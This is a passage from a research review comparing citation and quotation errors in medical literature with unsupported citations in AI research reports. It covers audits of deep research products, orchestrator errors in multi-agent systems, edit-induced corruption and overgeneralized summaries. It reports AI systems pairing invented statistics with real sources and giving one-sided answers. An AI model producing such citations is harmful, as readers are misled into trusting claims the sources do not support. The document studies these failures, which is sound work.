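Another option is to tell authors directly about problems with their citations. *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations* (DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre) describes the design of RetractoBot, a randomized trial of whether telling authors they have cited a retracted paper reduces later citations to it. The trial randomizes the retracted papers rather than the authors. The same design would suit misquotation. Researchers could collect often misquoted papers, choose half at random, write to everyone who has misquoted those, and compare how later authors describe the two halves.

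### What the flat error rate rules out

Quotation error rates have shown no clear change in forty years, which could mean either that the remedies don't work or that few journals use them. The trend can't separate these explanations very well. If a share *a* of journals adopts a check that removes a share *r* of errors, an initial error rate of 17% becomes

17% × (1 − *a* × *r*)

If one journal in ten began checking quotations and halved its errors, the overall rate would fall from 17% to 16.2%, a change too small for any existing set of audits to detect. If half of all journals did the same, the rate would fall to 12.8%, and the uncertainty around the trend allows for a fall of about that size over ten years. A minority of journals could therefore be using a very effective check without any detectable change in the average.

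The flat trend in quotation errors is stronger evidence against general advice. Auditors have been telling authors to read their sources since the 1980s, and any journal could repeat that advice for free. Bibliographic errors, by contrast, seem to have fallen once software did part of the work for authors. Changing what authors have to do when they submit a paper is therefore more promising than reminding them again to be careful.

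A trial could test whether asking authors for supporting passages reduces quotation errors, and it would not need to be very large. Editors could ask a random half of authors to supply the passages, then have raters check one quotation from each published article without knowing which group it came from. They would need about 240 articles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the total error rate from 17% to 8.5%, and about 550 in each group to detect a fall in major errors from 8% to 4%. The smaller trial would require about twice as much checking as the audit by Gazendam and colleagues, which covered 250 citations.

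## How often do AI research reports cite sources that do not support them?

Between 10% and 60% of the citations in reports from leading AI models and commercial deep research products do not support the statements they accompany, depending on the system and the audit. This range reflects real differences between systems as well as differences in the auditors' questions and scoring rules. Medicine's rate of about 17% falls within the range, but medical auditors count errors so differently that the figures can't simply be compared. In one direct comparison, experts found fewer unsupported citations in AI-written articles than in Wikipedia articles.

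### Links that work and claims that fail

In May 2026 Onweller and colleagues published an audit of 14 models. They put each model into a research agent with web search and had it write reports on questions from two public test sets. For each citation, they scored whether the link opened, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The results for eight of the models show the range:

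| Model | Links that opened | Relevant pages | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-source) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

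Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed to open, and 94% of its citations led to a relevant page, but fewer than half led to a page that supported the claim.

Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5. The three open-source models often failed earlier, producing a report with citations in only 17% to 40% of attempts.

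Small differences between models in the table may be due to chance, because each model may have answered far fewer than the 130 questions that Onweller and colleagues describe. They report that one model produced a cited report in 83.3% of attempts and another in 96.7%. Neither percentage matches a whole number of successes out of 130, but both fit 30 attempts (25 and 29 successes). If each model answered only 30 questions, a few bad reports could move its score by several points.

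The audit also included no model released since mid-2026, so it can't show how well the best current models cite their sources.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues then limited how many tool calls two of the models could make. A tool call is a single request to use a tool such as a search engine. The share of supported claims fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
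|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every limit, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models keep finding suitable pages, but information overload causes them to mix up facts from different sources as the amount of material grows.

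Most of the fall in GPT-5.4's score happened in two steps, between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150. From 10 to 100 calls, the score fell by only nine points. The starting figures may come from very few citations. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of claim-source pairs at each limit, but 11 out of 14 would give 78.6%, and 4 out of 5 would give 80.0%. Larger samples could produce the same percentages.

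The evidence for Opus 4.6 is weaker still. Its results fell from 74% at 10 calls to 58% at 150 calls, which would fit 29 of 39 pairs and 11 of 19 pairs. With samples that small, the fall could easily be chance.

Even if the decline is real, overload is only one possible explanation. A model that has read two pages can write only a short report about them, and it has few chances to cite the wrong page for a fact. After 150 tool calls, it may write a longer report with more specific claims, many of which combine several pages. It might be no worse at handling any particular claim. To test for overload, researchers would have to keep the claims the same and vary only how much other material the model had read.

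A report with a lower score can also contain more useful information. Suppose a short search yields ten claims, eight of them supported, and a long search yields 150, 60 of them supported. The long report is less reliable but contains over seven times as many supported claims, so someone who intends to check everything might reasonably prefer it.

### The same products with different scores

One of Onweller's two sets of questions came from an earlier audit with much better results. For *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) had specialists write 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and ran them through four commercial deep research products in April and May 2025. A model judged whether each cited page supported the statement it was cited for. The products' citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 90%.

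*DeepTRACE* tested some of the same companies' products in August 2025 and reached quite different conclusions. *DeepTRACE* took 303 questions from an earlier study of how people use these systems. Of these, 168 were about public controversies and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The researchers collected the answers from the products' public websites. Three companies appear in both audits:

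| Deep research product | Du and colleagues, spring 2025 | *DeepTRACE*, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| Google Gemini | 81.4% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 58.0% |

Perplexity ranked first of the three in one audit, and OpenAI ranked first in the other. The companies may have changed their products between the audits, and OpenAI's had moved to GPT-5. But it seems unlikely that both Google's and Perplexity's citations got 30 points worse within a few months. Differences in the audits' questions and scoring probably explain much of the gap.

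A system's citation accuracy can change with the questions alone. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) kept the scoring method of *DeepResearch Bench* but used new tasks with stricter demands for factual accuracy and citation, and citation accuracy fell for most systems. Users whose questions are harder than a benchmark's tasks should therefore expect lower accuracy than the system's score on that benchmark.

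Du and colleagues' results are also evidence against the simple trade-off between number of citations and accuracy that Onweller and colleagues suggest from their own figures. Gemini's deep research reports averaged 111 supported citations and Grok's only eight, but their accuracy was nearly the same, at 81% and 84%. One of Perplexity's ordinary search models also averaged eight supported citations, but its accuracy was 39%.

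Citation accuracy ranged from 39% to 79% across the deep research products in *DeepTRACE*. Some of the paper's other figures need caution. It reports that no listed source supported 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's deep research answers. An average answer had about 30 statements, about seven of them relevant to the question, so only about 0.2 relevant statements per answer would have had support. Yet the average answer had about six citations, and 58% of them, or three to four, supported their statements. Both results can be correct only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The paper also gives two accuracy figures for Gemini, 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text.

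### One-sided answers

*DeepTRACE* used the 168 controversial questions to test for one-sided replies, a fault that checks of individual citations can't find. Many of the questions lean towards an answer, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A model judge labelled each statement in the reply as for, against or neutral towards the position in the question. The researchers called a reply one-sided if it had no statements for the position or no statements against it.

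OpenAI's deep research answers were one-sided for 55% of these questions, Gemini's for 80% and Microsoft Copilot's for 95%. The test was lenient, since an answer with 20 statements on one side and one on the other would count as balanced. But the wording of the questions is partly responsible. Someone who asks why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels is asking for reasons, and an answer that lists them does what the user requested. I find it more worrying that OpenAI's system could argue for either side of the same debate, depending on how the user framed the question.

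Balance and citation accuracy did not go together. ARI, a research product from You.com, gave no one-sided answers, but it had the lowest citation accuracy of the deep research products, at 39%. OpenAI's system had the highest accuracy but gave one-sided answers more than half the time. Its readers could find most of the citations correct and still miss the evidence on the other side, like readers of the diet reviews that cited only the Oslo trial.

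*DeepTRACE* counted an answer as overconfident if it was one-sided and written in the most confident tone. Fewer than 20% of answers from the deep research products it scored on this measure were overconfident, compared with 82% from Perplexity's ordinary search. Readers of a one-sided research report may therefore get some hedging, but they won't learn from it which arguments are missing.

### Answers to medical questions

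The audit closest in subject to the medical literature covers shorter answers rather than research reports. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 common medical questions. Their software, SourceCheckup, split each answer into statements and checked each one against the sources the model provided, making 58,000 comparisons in total.

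Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. The same system can therefore look much better or worse depending on whether statements or whole answers are counted.

They also show that the errors cluster. Suppose an answer has five statements and each has an independent 30% chance of lacking support. The chance that at least one of them does is

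1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

If errors were spread evenly across answers, 83% of answers would contain at least one. The actual share was nearly half, so GPT-4o must have given some answers with good sources throughout and others with several unsupported statements. A reader who finds one bad citation in an answer therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of its citations.

An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), tested five models, including GPT-4 with a search engine. Nearly half of that system's answers were also not fully supported by the sources it cited. GPT-4o showed little improvement over GPT-4, although the two versions of the study used different sets of questions.

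All these models are now old. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, from November 2026, still cites the 30% figure as previous work, but that figure is for GPT-4o and shouldn't be applied to current systems.

### One paragraph under two scoring rules

Much of the disagreement between audits could come from rules that readers of the headline figures never see. Suppose an AI report contains this paragraph about a town's trams, with two citations, A and B, after the last sentence:

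| Sentence | What source A contains | What source B contains |
|---|---|---|
| The town opened its tram line in 1901. | the whole claim | nothing on it |
| It closed the line in 1958. | the whole claim | nothing on it |
| Buses had become cheaper to run. | nothing on it | nothing on it |
| By then the trams carried 2 million passengers a year, half as many as in 1940. [A] [B] | 2 million in 1958 | 4 million in 1940 |

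Onweller and colleagues use a parser, a program that matches citations to sentences. It assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, because models often use one reference for several related claims. Here it would assign both sources to all four sentences, making eight pairs. The judge then assesses each pair separately. Only the pairs linking source A to the first and second sentences pass, so the score is two out of eight, or 25%.

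Liu and colleagues would score the citations differently. They would assign A and B only to the last sentence and count both citations as correct, because the two sources together support all of it. Citation precision would be 100%, but their measure of citation recall would be only 25%, because three of the four sentences have no citation of their own.

Most readers would probably judge the paragraph more sensibly than either rule allows. They would assume that the two sources cover the whole paragraph, find support for three of the four sentences, and object only to the one about buses, which gives a score of 75%. Onweller's rule counts against the last sentence because no single page contains both passenger figures, while the precision measure leaves out the sentence about buses. Onweller and colleagues don't report how their models would have scored under another rule, so we can't tell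 how much their rule lowered the scores.

The score also depends on how an audit counts partial support. If source A's 2 million and source B's 4 million each earned a pass for the last sentence, the score under the first rule would double to 50%. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) suggests that this choice has a large effect in practice. It asked models to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotes from sources. For most models, the quotes gave at least partial support to the vast majority of claims, but the models did much worse when the quotes had to support a claim in full. An audit that allows only a yes or a no has to count all the partly supported claims as either supported or unsupported.

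Other choices in Onweller's audit lower the scores. The judge failed a claim if the cited page contradicted it, if the page did not mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. This is reasonable for readers, since none of these pages confirms the claim, but it groups three different faults together. In *CompareDR* (2026), a more recent benchmark, the judge labels contradiction, partial support and insufficient material separately, and does not treat a page that failed to load as a contradiction.

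Onweller's relevance judge was also given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words in English. It could therefore mark a long report irrelevant if the claim's topic came up only after that point. The published description mentions no such limit for the factual check, so the limit probably doesn't explain the low support figures.

The method of averaging can change a score even when everyone agrees on which citations are correct. Du and colleagues calculate each report's accuracy and then average across reports. If one report has 50 correct citations out of 100 and another has nine out of ten, their method gives 70%, the average of 50% and 90%. Pooling the citations gives 59 correct out of 110, or 54%. Du and colleagues also count a fact only once if a report repeats it with the same link, so this repetition doesn't affect the score.

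### Can these rates be compared with medicine's 17%?

Turning the accuracy figures into error rates makes the comparison look simple:

| | Medical audits | Onweller and colleagues, leading models | *DeepTRACE*, deep research | Du and colleagues, deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | a passage and its reference | a sentence and a link, including earlier uncited sentences | a statement and a cited page | a distinct fact and a link |
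| Partial support | usually a minor error | pass or fail | pass or fail | pass or fail |
| Sources | mostly journal articles | web pages | web pages | web pages |
| Rater | people | a model | a model | a model |
| Error rate | 17% | 23–61% | 21–61% | 10–22% |

On these figures, the best deep research product in 2025 misquoted sources less often than medical authors do, and the worst misquoted them more than three times as often. Both conclusions are uncertain, because the differences in method don't all bias the results in the same direction.

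Some differences between the medical and AI audits make AI systems look worse. Medical auditors often accept a group of references if together they support the claim, while Onweller's judge assesses each link separately. Web pages can also change after a system reads them and before an auditor checks them, while printed articles rarely change. A pass-or-fail judge may fail minor errors as well as major ones, so the AI figures should be compared with medicine's total error rate of 17% rather than its 8% rate for major errors.

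Others make AI systems look better. For example, the AI audits don't count secondary quotation as an error, so a news story about a study can count as support for the study's result.

Co-authors, reviewers and editors have also had a chance to correct a journal article before it is audited, even if they seldom check its quotations. An AI report goes straight from the system to the user. Comparing the published article with the AI report is fair for someone deciding which to trust, but it is a less fair test of whether a model reads sources more accurately than a person, since a doctor's first draft might contain more errors than the printed paper.

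The measured rate of unsupported citations may depend most on the choice of rater. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied one automated judge to both human and AI writing. The judge is a small language model that compares a claim with the title and abstract of the cited paper. In clinical practice guidelines (documents that advise doctors on treatment) published between 2015 and 2025, it rated 54% of about 57,000 citations as supported.

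They also had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions without searching the web. Across five common reference styles, the judge found no support for 43% to 56% of GPT-4o's claims and 45% to 53% of GPT-5's, counting only citations that matched a real paper. By this measure, the guideline authors did about as badly as the models did when citing papers from memory.

Nearly half of the guideline citations lacked support in the source's abstract, but not all of these are misquotations. An abstract leaves out most of a paper, so a correct claim about a side effect or a subgroup may have no support there. The judge marked only 5% of the guideline citations as contradicting their source and 41% as neither supported nor contradicted. Two people checked 100 of the supposed contradictions and confirmed 32.

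Judging quotations from abstracts alone probably lowers the guideline authors' scores more than GPT-5's, because the guideline authors could draw on details from the full papers. The study also excluded GPT-5's citations to papers that could not be found, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 quoted as accurately as they did. But it does show how much the measured error rate depends on the method. Human raters with access to full papers find errors in about 17% of medical quotations, while an automated judge with only abstracts failed 46% of similar quotations. A machine-scored error rate for AI reports therefore needs to be compared with a machine-scored rate for human writing.

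Human raters also make mistakes. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims from AI research reports. Working unaided, the specialists gave the right verdict on only 60.8% of a set of claims whose answers the researchers already knew. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after further rounds in which experts audited and revised earlier verdicts. The specialists had to decide whether a claim was true, which is harder than comparing it with one cited page. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any audit in which each rater makes a single pass.

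### AI articles against Wikipedia

At least one team has had the same experts judge human and AI citations under the same rules. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's system, WikiCrow, which searches scientific papers and writes encyclopedia articles about human genes. The team used it to generate articles on 240 genes that already had full Wikipedia articles. They then sampled 375 statements from both sets of articles, shuffled them and gave them to experts who did not know whether each came from WikiCrow or Wikipedia.

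The experts discarded some of the statements and graded the remaining 340:

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements graded | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Unsupported, as a share of cited statements | 13.9% | 28.8% |

The last row is the closest to a medical quotation error rate. The gap in cited but unsupported statements is 11 percentage points, though with samples of this size the true gap could plausibly be from 3 to 20 points. The observed gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0075).

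Skarlinski and colleagues then sorted the unsupported statements by cause. In 12 WikiCrow statements and 26 Wikipedia statements, the text contradicted its sources, went beyond them or had no basis in them. Another 10 statements in WikiCrow and 16 in Wikipedia had misplaced citations, where a different source in the article probably did support the statement or the cited source was too broad, such as a link to a whole database. Most of WikiCrow's advantage therefore came from having fewer errors of the first type.

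This is good evidence that an AI system can cite more accurately than a widely used human reference work, and it dates from 2024, when models were much weaker. But the test favoured the AI system. FutureHouse, the non-profit research lab that made WikiCrow, designed and ran it. The system worked from scientific papers rather than the open web, and gene articles follow a fixed pattern, with sections on topics such as structure and function. Wikipedia is also a fairly weak comparison. Its volunteers edit each other's sentences over many years, often without checking the reference that follows, and its error rate of 28.8% is well above medicine's 17%. A comparison with review articles by specialists could have given a different result.

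### What a fair comparison would need

A fair audit would give human specialists and AI systems the same questions and the same access to sources, then put all the reports into one format so that raters couldn't guess who wrote them. In medicine, the obvious human reports to use would be recent review articles on narrow questions, with the AI systems limited to papers published before each review. The auditors would have to choose questions whose published reviews the AI systems couldn't find and copy.

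Raters would then check randomly chosen claim-source pairs, with access to the full source. A single overall score for each report would be inadequate. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) had leading models rate whole reports from 0 to 10 in *LiveResearchBench*, and the ratings agreed with human judgments less than 60% of the time, partly because a model that rated a report highly overall seldom checked each sentence for errors.

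The raters would also need rules for cases that existing audits treat differently. They could grade errors as major or minor, as medical auditors do, and separately record secondary quotations and sources they cannot read. For claims with several references, they could report a score for each source and one for the group. Readers could then calculate the error rate under whichever rule they prefer. The raters should also count statements that needed a citation but had none.

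Such an audit would be large but not impossible. Suppose the human reports misquote 17% of their sources and the AI reports 25%. An audit would need about 400 pairs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if errors were independent. Since errors cluster within reports, it would need more. With five pairs from each report and a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same report, the sample grows by a factor of

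1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4

That makes about 560 pairs from 113 reports in each group. The two researchers who checked 500 citations in science journals took two months. At that pace, one rater would need about nine months to check all the pairs, and a second independent rater would double the work.

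## Where in an AI research system do citation errors begin?

In Nvidia's AI-Q, more than four in five of the citation errors that reach the reader begin with the orchestrator, the component that writes the final report. Yet the orchestrator gets far fewer of its sentences wrong than the researcher agents whose notes it works from. Hirsch and colleagues found this by testing the parts of three open-source systems separately. Other experiments have found that a model can also damage a claim or its citation by editing a document repeatedly, summarizing a finding too broadly, or choosing a citation only after producing the answer.

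### Testing each component against its own inputs

Hirsch and colleagues ran AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit on 20 research tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per component for each task. They compared each sentence with the material the component had received, which they assumed was correct, whereas an ordinary audit compares the final report with the pages it cites. Under their method, a researcher agent that accurately repeats a false summary passes, and the component that wrote the summary fails.

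For each sentence, a model judge looks for supporting passages in the component's inputs. If it finds full support, it removes the passages that have no citation and checks again. Finally, it removes the passages whose citations are missing from the sentence itself. The step at which support fails decides the label:

| Error | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The inputs don't fully support the sentence | Commands for a Google cloud service that its manual doesn't contain |
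| Reliance on uncited input | Some of the support comes from a note with no citation | Advice on inspecting trading models, taken partly from an uncited note |
| Uncited output | The inputs had a citation but the sentence has none | Warren Buffett's statement about his holdings |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence has a citation but needs others too | PwC's investment as a percentage of its fees |

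Each sentence gets one label, so a sentence that is both unsupported and uncited counts as a hallucination. The components differed enormously in how many of their sentences or snippets were wrong:

| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | |
| Search summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter (drafts chapters) | | 61.6% | |
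| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Components that copy or summarize a single page do well, while most that combine several sources do badly. AI-Q's search summaries each cover all the pages returned for a query, while the other two systems summarize each page separately. The judge matched human labels only about three times in four, so gaps of a few points mean little, but its errors can't explain a pattern this strong.

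Weak models can't explain all of the errors. MS-Agent uses its smallest model, GPT-5 nano, for the single-page summaries, which were almost always right, and the larger GPT-5 mini for the researcher's notes, which were wrong nearly half the time. Model strength still matters. TrajectoryKit uses one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, in every role, and it got 15% of its single-page summaries wrong.

### Why most errors start at the last step

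Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in final reports back to the component where they began. For each sentence that its cited sources did not support, they first checked whether the orchestrator had been faithful to its notes. If it had, they checked the researcher that wrote the relevant note, and so on until a component failed. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began at the orchestrator, 14.8% at a researcher and 0.4% at the searcher.

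Researchers get 70.8% of their sentences wrong but account for few of the errors in the report, partly because much of what they write never reaches it. The method also attributes more errors to the orchestrator in two ways. The search stops at the first failure it finds, so if a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, only the orchestrator's mistake counts. And if a researcher leaves a sentence uncited and the orchestrator uses it, the recorded error is the orchestrator's reliance on uncited input rather than the researcher's omission.

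The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator made the last mistake, not the share that would remain if the notes were perfect.

About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, mostly sentences with no citation at all, and the rest were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, 99% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes. Some occurred because the report occasionally cited the code number of one of the system's internal notes, which means nothing to a reader. By contrast, hallucinations made up 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source. Only 7.1% of TrajectoryKit's sentences that needed support had it, yet its reports were competitive with MS-Agent's on a standard measure of report quality.

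Outsiders can't run the same test on commercial products, which show users only part of their work. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed what they could from the visible steps of five commercial products and one open-source system, on 100 tasks chosen because they tend to cause errors. Depending on the system, 10% to 15% of claims had no support in anything it had retrieved. Another 7% to 21% were supported by a retrieved page, but not the one cited. Misplaced citations therefore also occur outside the systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined, and in several products they are about as common as claims with no retrieved support.

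### One error from search to report

One AI-Q report covered the US Space Force's plans to monitor the region between the Earth and the Moon. A search service summarized the pages it had found on a new coordination office. The summary stated that the office would share its tracking data with NASA, allies and civilian users, and that the data would go into joint databases, but none of the pages contained these commitments.

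A researcher agent repeated the claim about joint databases and attached two web addresses that the search service had supplied. The orchestrator then wrote that, according to public reporting, there were plans to put the data into shared databases, and cited three articles.

Only the search summary failed its test, because both later components accurately reported what they had received. Yet a claim with no source now cited three real articles on the right subject, so a glance at the links would have reassured a reader. The wording had also become more cautious, changing from what the office "will" do to what it plans to do, which is the reverse of citation transmutation. In another chain, the orchestrator turned a researcher's invented software commands into vague advice about scheduling, which kept the citation but was harder to recognize as false.

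### How well does a relay model fit?

A simple model shows why the likeness to a game of telephone is worrying. Suppose a claim passes through four handovers. Each keeps it intact with probability 0.95, whatever happened at the others, and no later step repairs any damage. The chance that the claim arrives intact is

0.95⁴ = 0.81

A system whose every part is 95% reliable would get nearly one claim in five wrong.

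The Space Force example fits the assumption that errors are not corrected later. So does an experiment in *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), in which models passed messages along a chain with instructions to restate them faithfully. Once a wrong detail was present in a chain of weak models, it was still there three handovers later in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the message format.

It is less certain that information is lost steadily at each handover. The same experiment found no such loss with strong models. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found a loss with all six models it tested, but on a harder task, in which models had to pass on rules they had worked out themselves. Most of that loss came from summarizing earlier summaries, and it disappeared when the models wrote each summary from the original record.

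We can use the component error rates to test the relay model on real systems. If mistakes were independent and permanent, the final report's recall would be the product of the success rates at each step. For AI-Q, starting from the snippets, that product is 0.962 × 0.292 × 0.691 = 0.19.

| System | Recall predicted by the relay model | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 19% | 58.7% |
| MS-Agent | 17% | 28.5% |
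| TrajectoryKit | 3% | 7.1% |

All three systems did better than the model predicts, and AI-Q did three times as well as predicted. One reason is that the orchestrator doesn't pick sentences from the notes at random. In AI-Q, each note also includes the original snippets, so the orchestrator doesn't have to rely on the researcher's wording. Some mistakes in a note also don't cause citation errors in the report. If a researcher leaves out one of two citations, the orchestrator can still cite a page that supports the claim.

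The relay model also spreads errors too evenly across the steps. With four equally reliable handovers, tracing errors backwards would stop at the last one in only 27% of cases (0.05 / 0.185), compared with 84.7% for AI-Q's orchestrator. The component tests suggest improving the steps that combine sources, whatever the length of the chain, whereas the relay model would suggest removing handovers.

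### Two cheap fixes

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One removed the researchers' notes and gave the orchestrator only the raw snippets from the pages they cited. The other kept the notes and added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
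| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 |
| Raw snippets instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 |
| Instruction not to use uncited information | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. Recall rose by about five points in each case, which is little more than one standard error, so the improvement could easily be chance. The unmodified system's recall was 58.7% on the earlier set of 20 tasks, so changing the tasks alone affected recall more than either fix did. All three versions worked on the same 50 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might have given a clearer answer, but the paper doesn't report one. The evidence that snippets improve precision is somewhat stronger, and that improvement fits the finding that summaries of summaries cause most of the loss between agents. Neither fix lowered the quality of the reports.

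The instruction seems to have mainly reduced the number of sentences with no citation, which fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Combining the error shares with the recall figures gives a count per 100 sentences that needed a source. Uncited sentences fell from about 14 to 3, but sentences with incomplete citations or uncited material rose from about 7 to 11, and the orchestrator's hallucinations stayed at about 9. These counts are only approximate, because the original shares come from the smaller set of tasks. They suggest that the orchestrator added citations more often, but not always the right ones, much as authors who received an editor's longest letter mainly fixed the format of their references.

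### Damage from repeated editing

The orchestrators of AI-Q and MS-Agent revise their reports after drafting them, and TrajectoryKit's replaces the entire draft with each revision. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured what repeated editing does to a document. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, with pairs of editing instructions in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model had to split an organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. A model that made no mistakes would return the original document, so any difference is damage from the editing.

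Each test had ten such pairs, or 20 edits. The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Score after 20 edits if every pair did equal damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

The last column applies the relay model to the first score, and it overestimates the damage for all three. The losses were also uneven. For GPT-5.4, sudden drops of at least ten points caused 81% of the damage, yet 45% of its runs had no such drop in 20 edits. Among AI reports that have been revised many times, some are therefore likely to be nearly intact and others to have several serious errors.

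Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. Alteration is worse in a cited report because the altered sentence may keep a citation that supported the earlier version. Tasks that reorganized a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local changes, and assembling a report from notes is more like reorganizing a document. GPT-5.4 also did worse with long documents and when irrelevant files were present.

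These results may overstate the danger to research reports. Laban and colleagues did not measure citations, few reports go through 20 large reorganizations, and stronger models have appeared since. The damage also isn't inevitable, since nearly all the models handled Python code without loss.

The closest human parallel is a co-author who revises a sentence without checking the reference beside it, but that co-author leaves the other sentences alone. In the main experiment, models wrote out each changed file in full, so they could alter a number in a paragraph that nobody had asked them to touch. File-editing tools did not help the four models tested with them. Checking only the sentences meant to change would be reasonable after a human revision, but after an AI revision someone needs to compare the whole document with the previous version.

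### Summaries that claim more than the paper

A researcher agent can also damage a claim the first time it summarizes a source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarized. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it did any of the following:

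- described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

In one case, a trial found that certain weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, omitting the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

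The table gives the share of texts with a generalized conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and some of the models' summaries of them:

| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test the explanation. The Claude models were the exception, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

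These percentages count generalizations, which are not always errors. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer, and DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated". That counts as a generalization, but few auditors would call it a misquotation. The dulaglutide summary is more serious, because a doctor could act on the word "safe".

For 100 medical articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices might have done worse than the experts, because they have more reason to exaggerate.

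All these models are now out of date, but newer ones still overstate their sources in at least one way. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked current models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers that the models could not have seen. The models claimed 43 times that an existing paper came close to answering one of the questions, and 34 of these claims were wrong because the paper differed in several important respects. When asked to check those papers separately, the models rejected 31 of the 34 claims. These errors overstate how much a paper covers rather than whom its results apply to, but they show that a model can make a claim about a source that it would reject if it checked the source.

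The closest human case is the 1980 letter on opioid addiction, whose hospital setting most authors who cited it left out. Those who had not read the letter could have avoided the mistake by reading it. The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested were given the source text and still left out its limits, so the standard advice to authors, to read the source, can't fix this problem. Separately checking each claim against its source looks more promising, at least for the kind of overstatement that Zyskind studied.

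### Citations chosen after the answer

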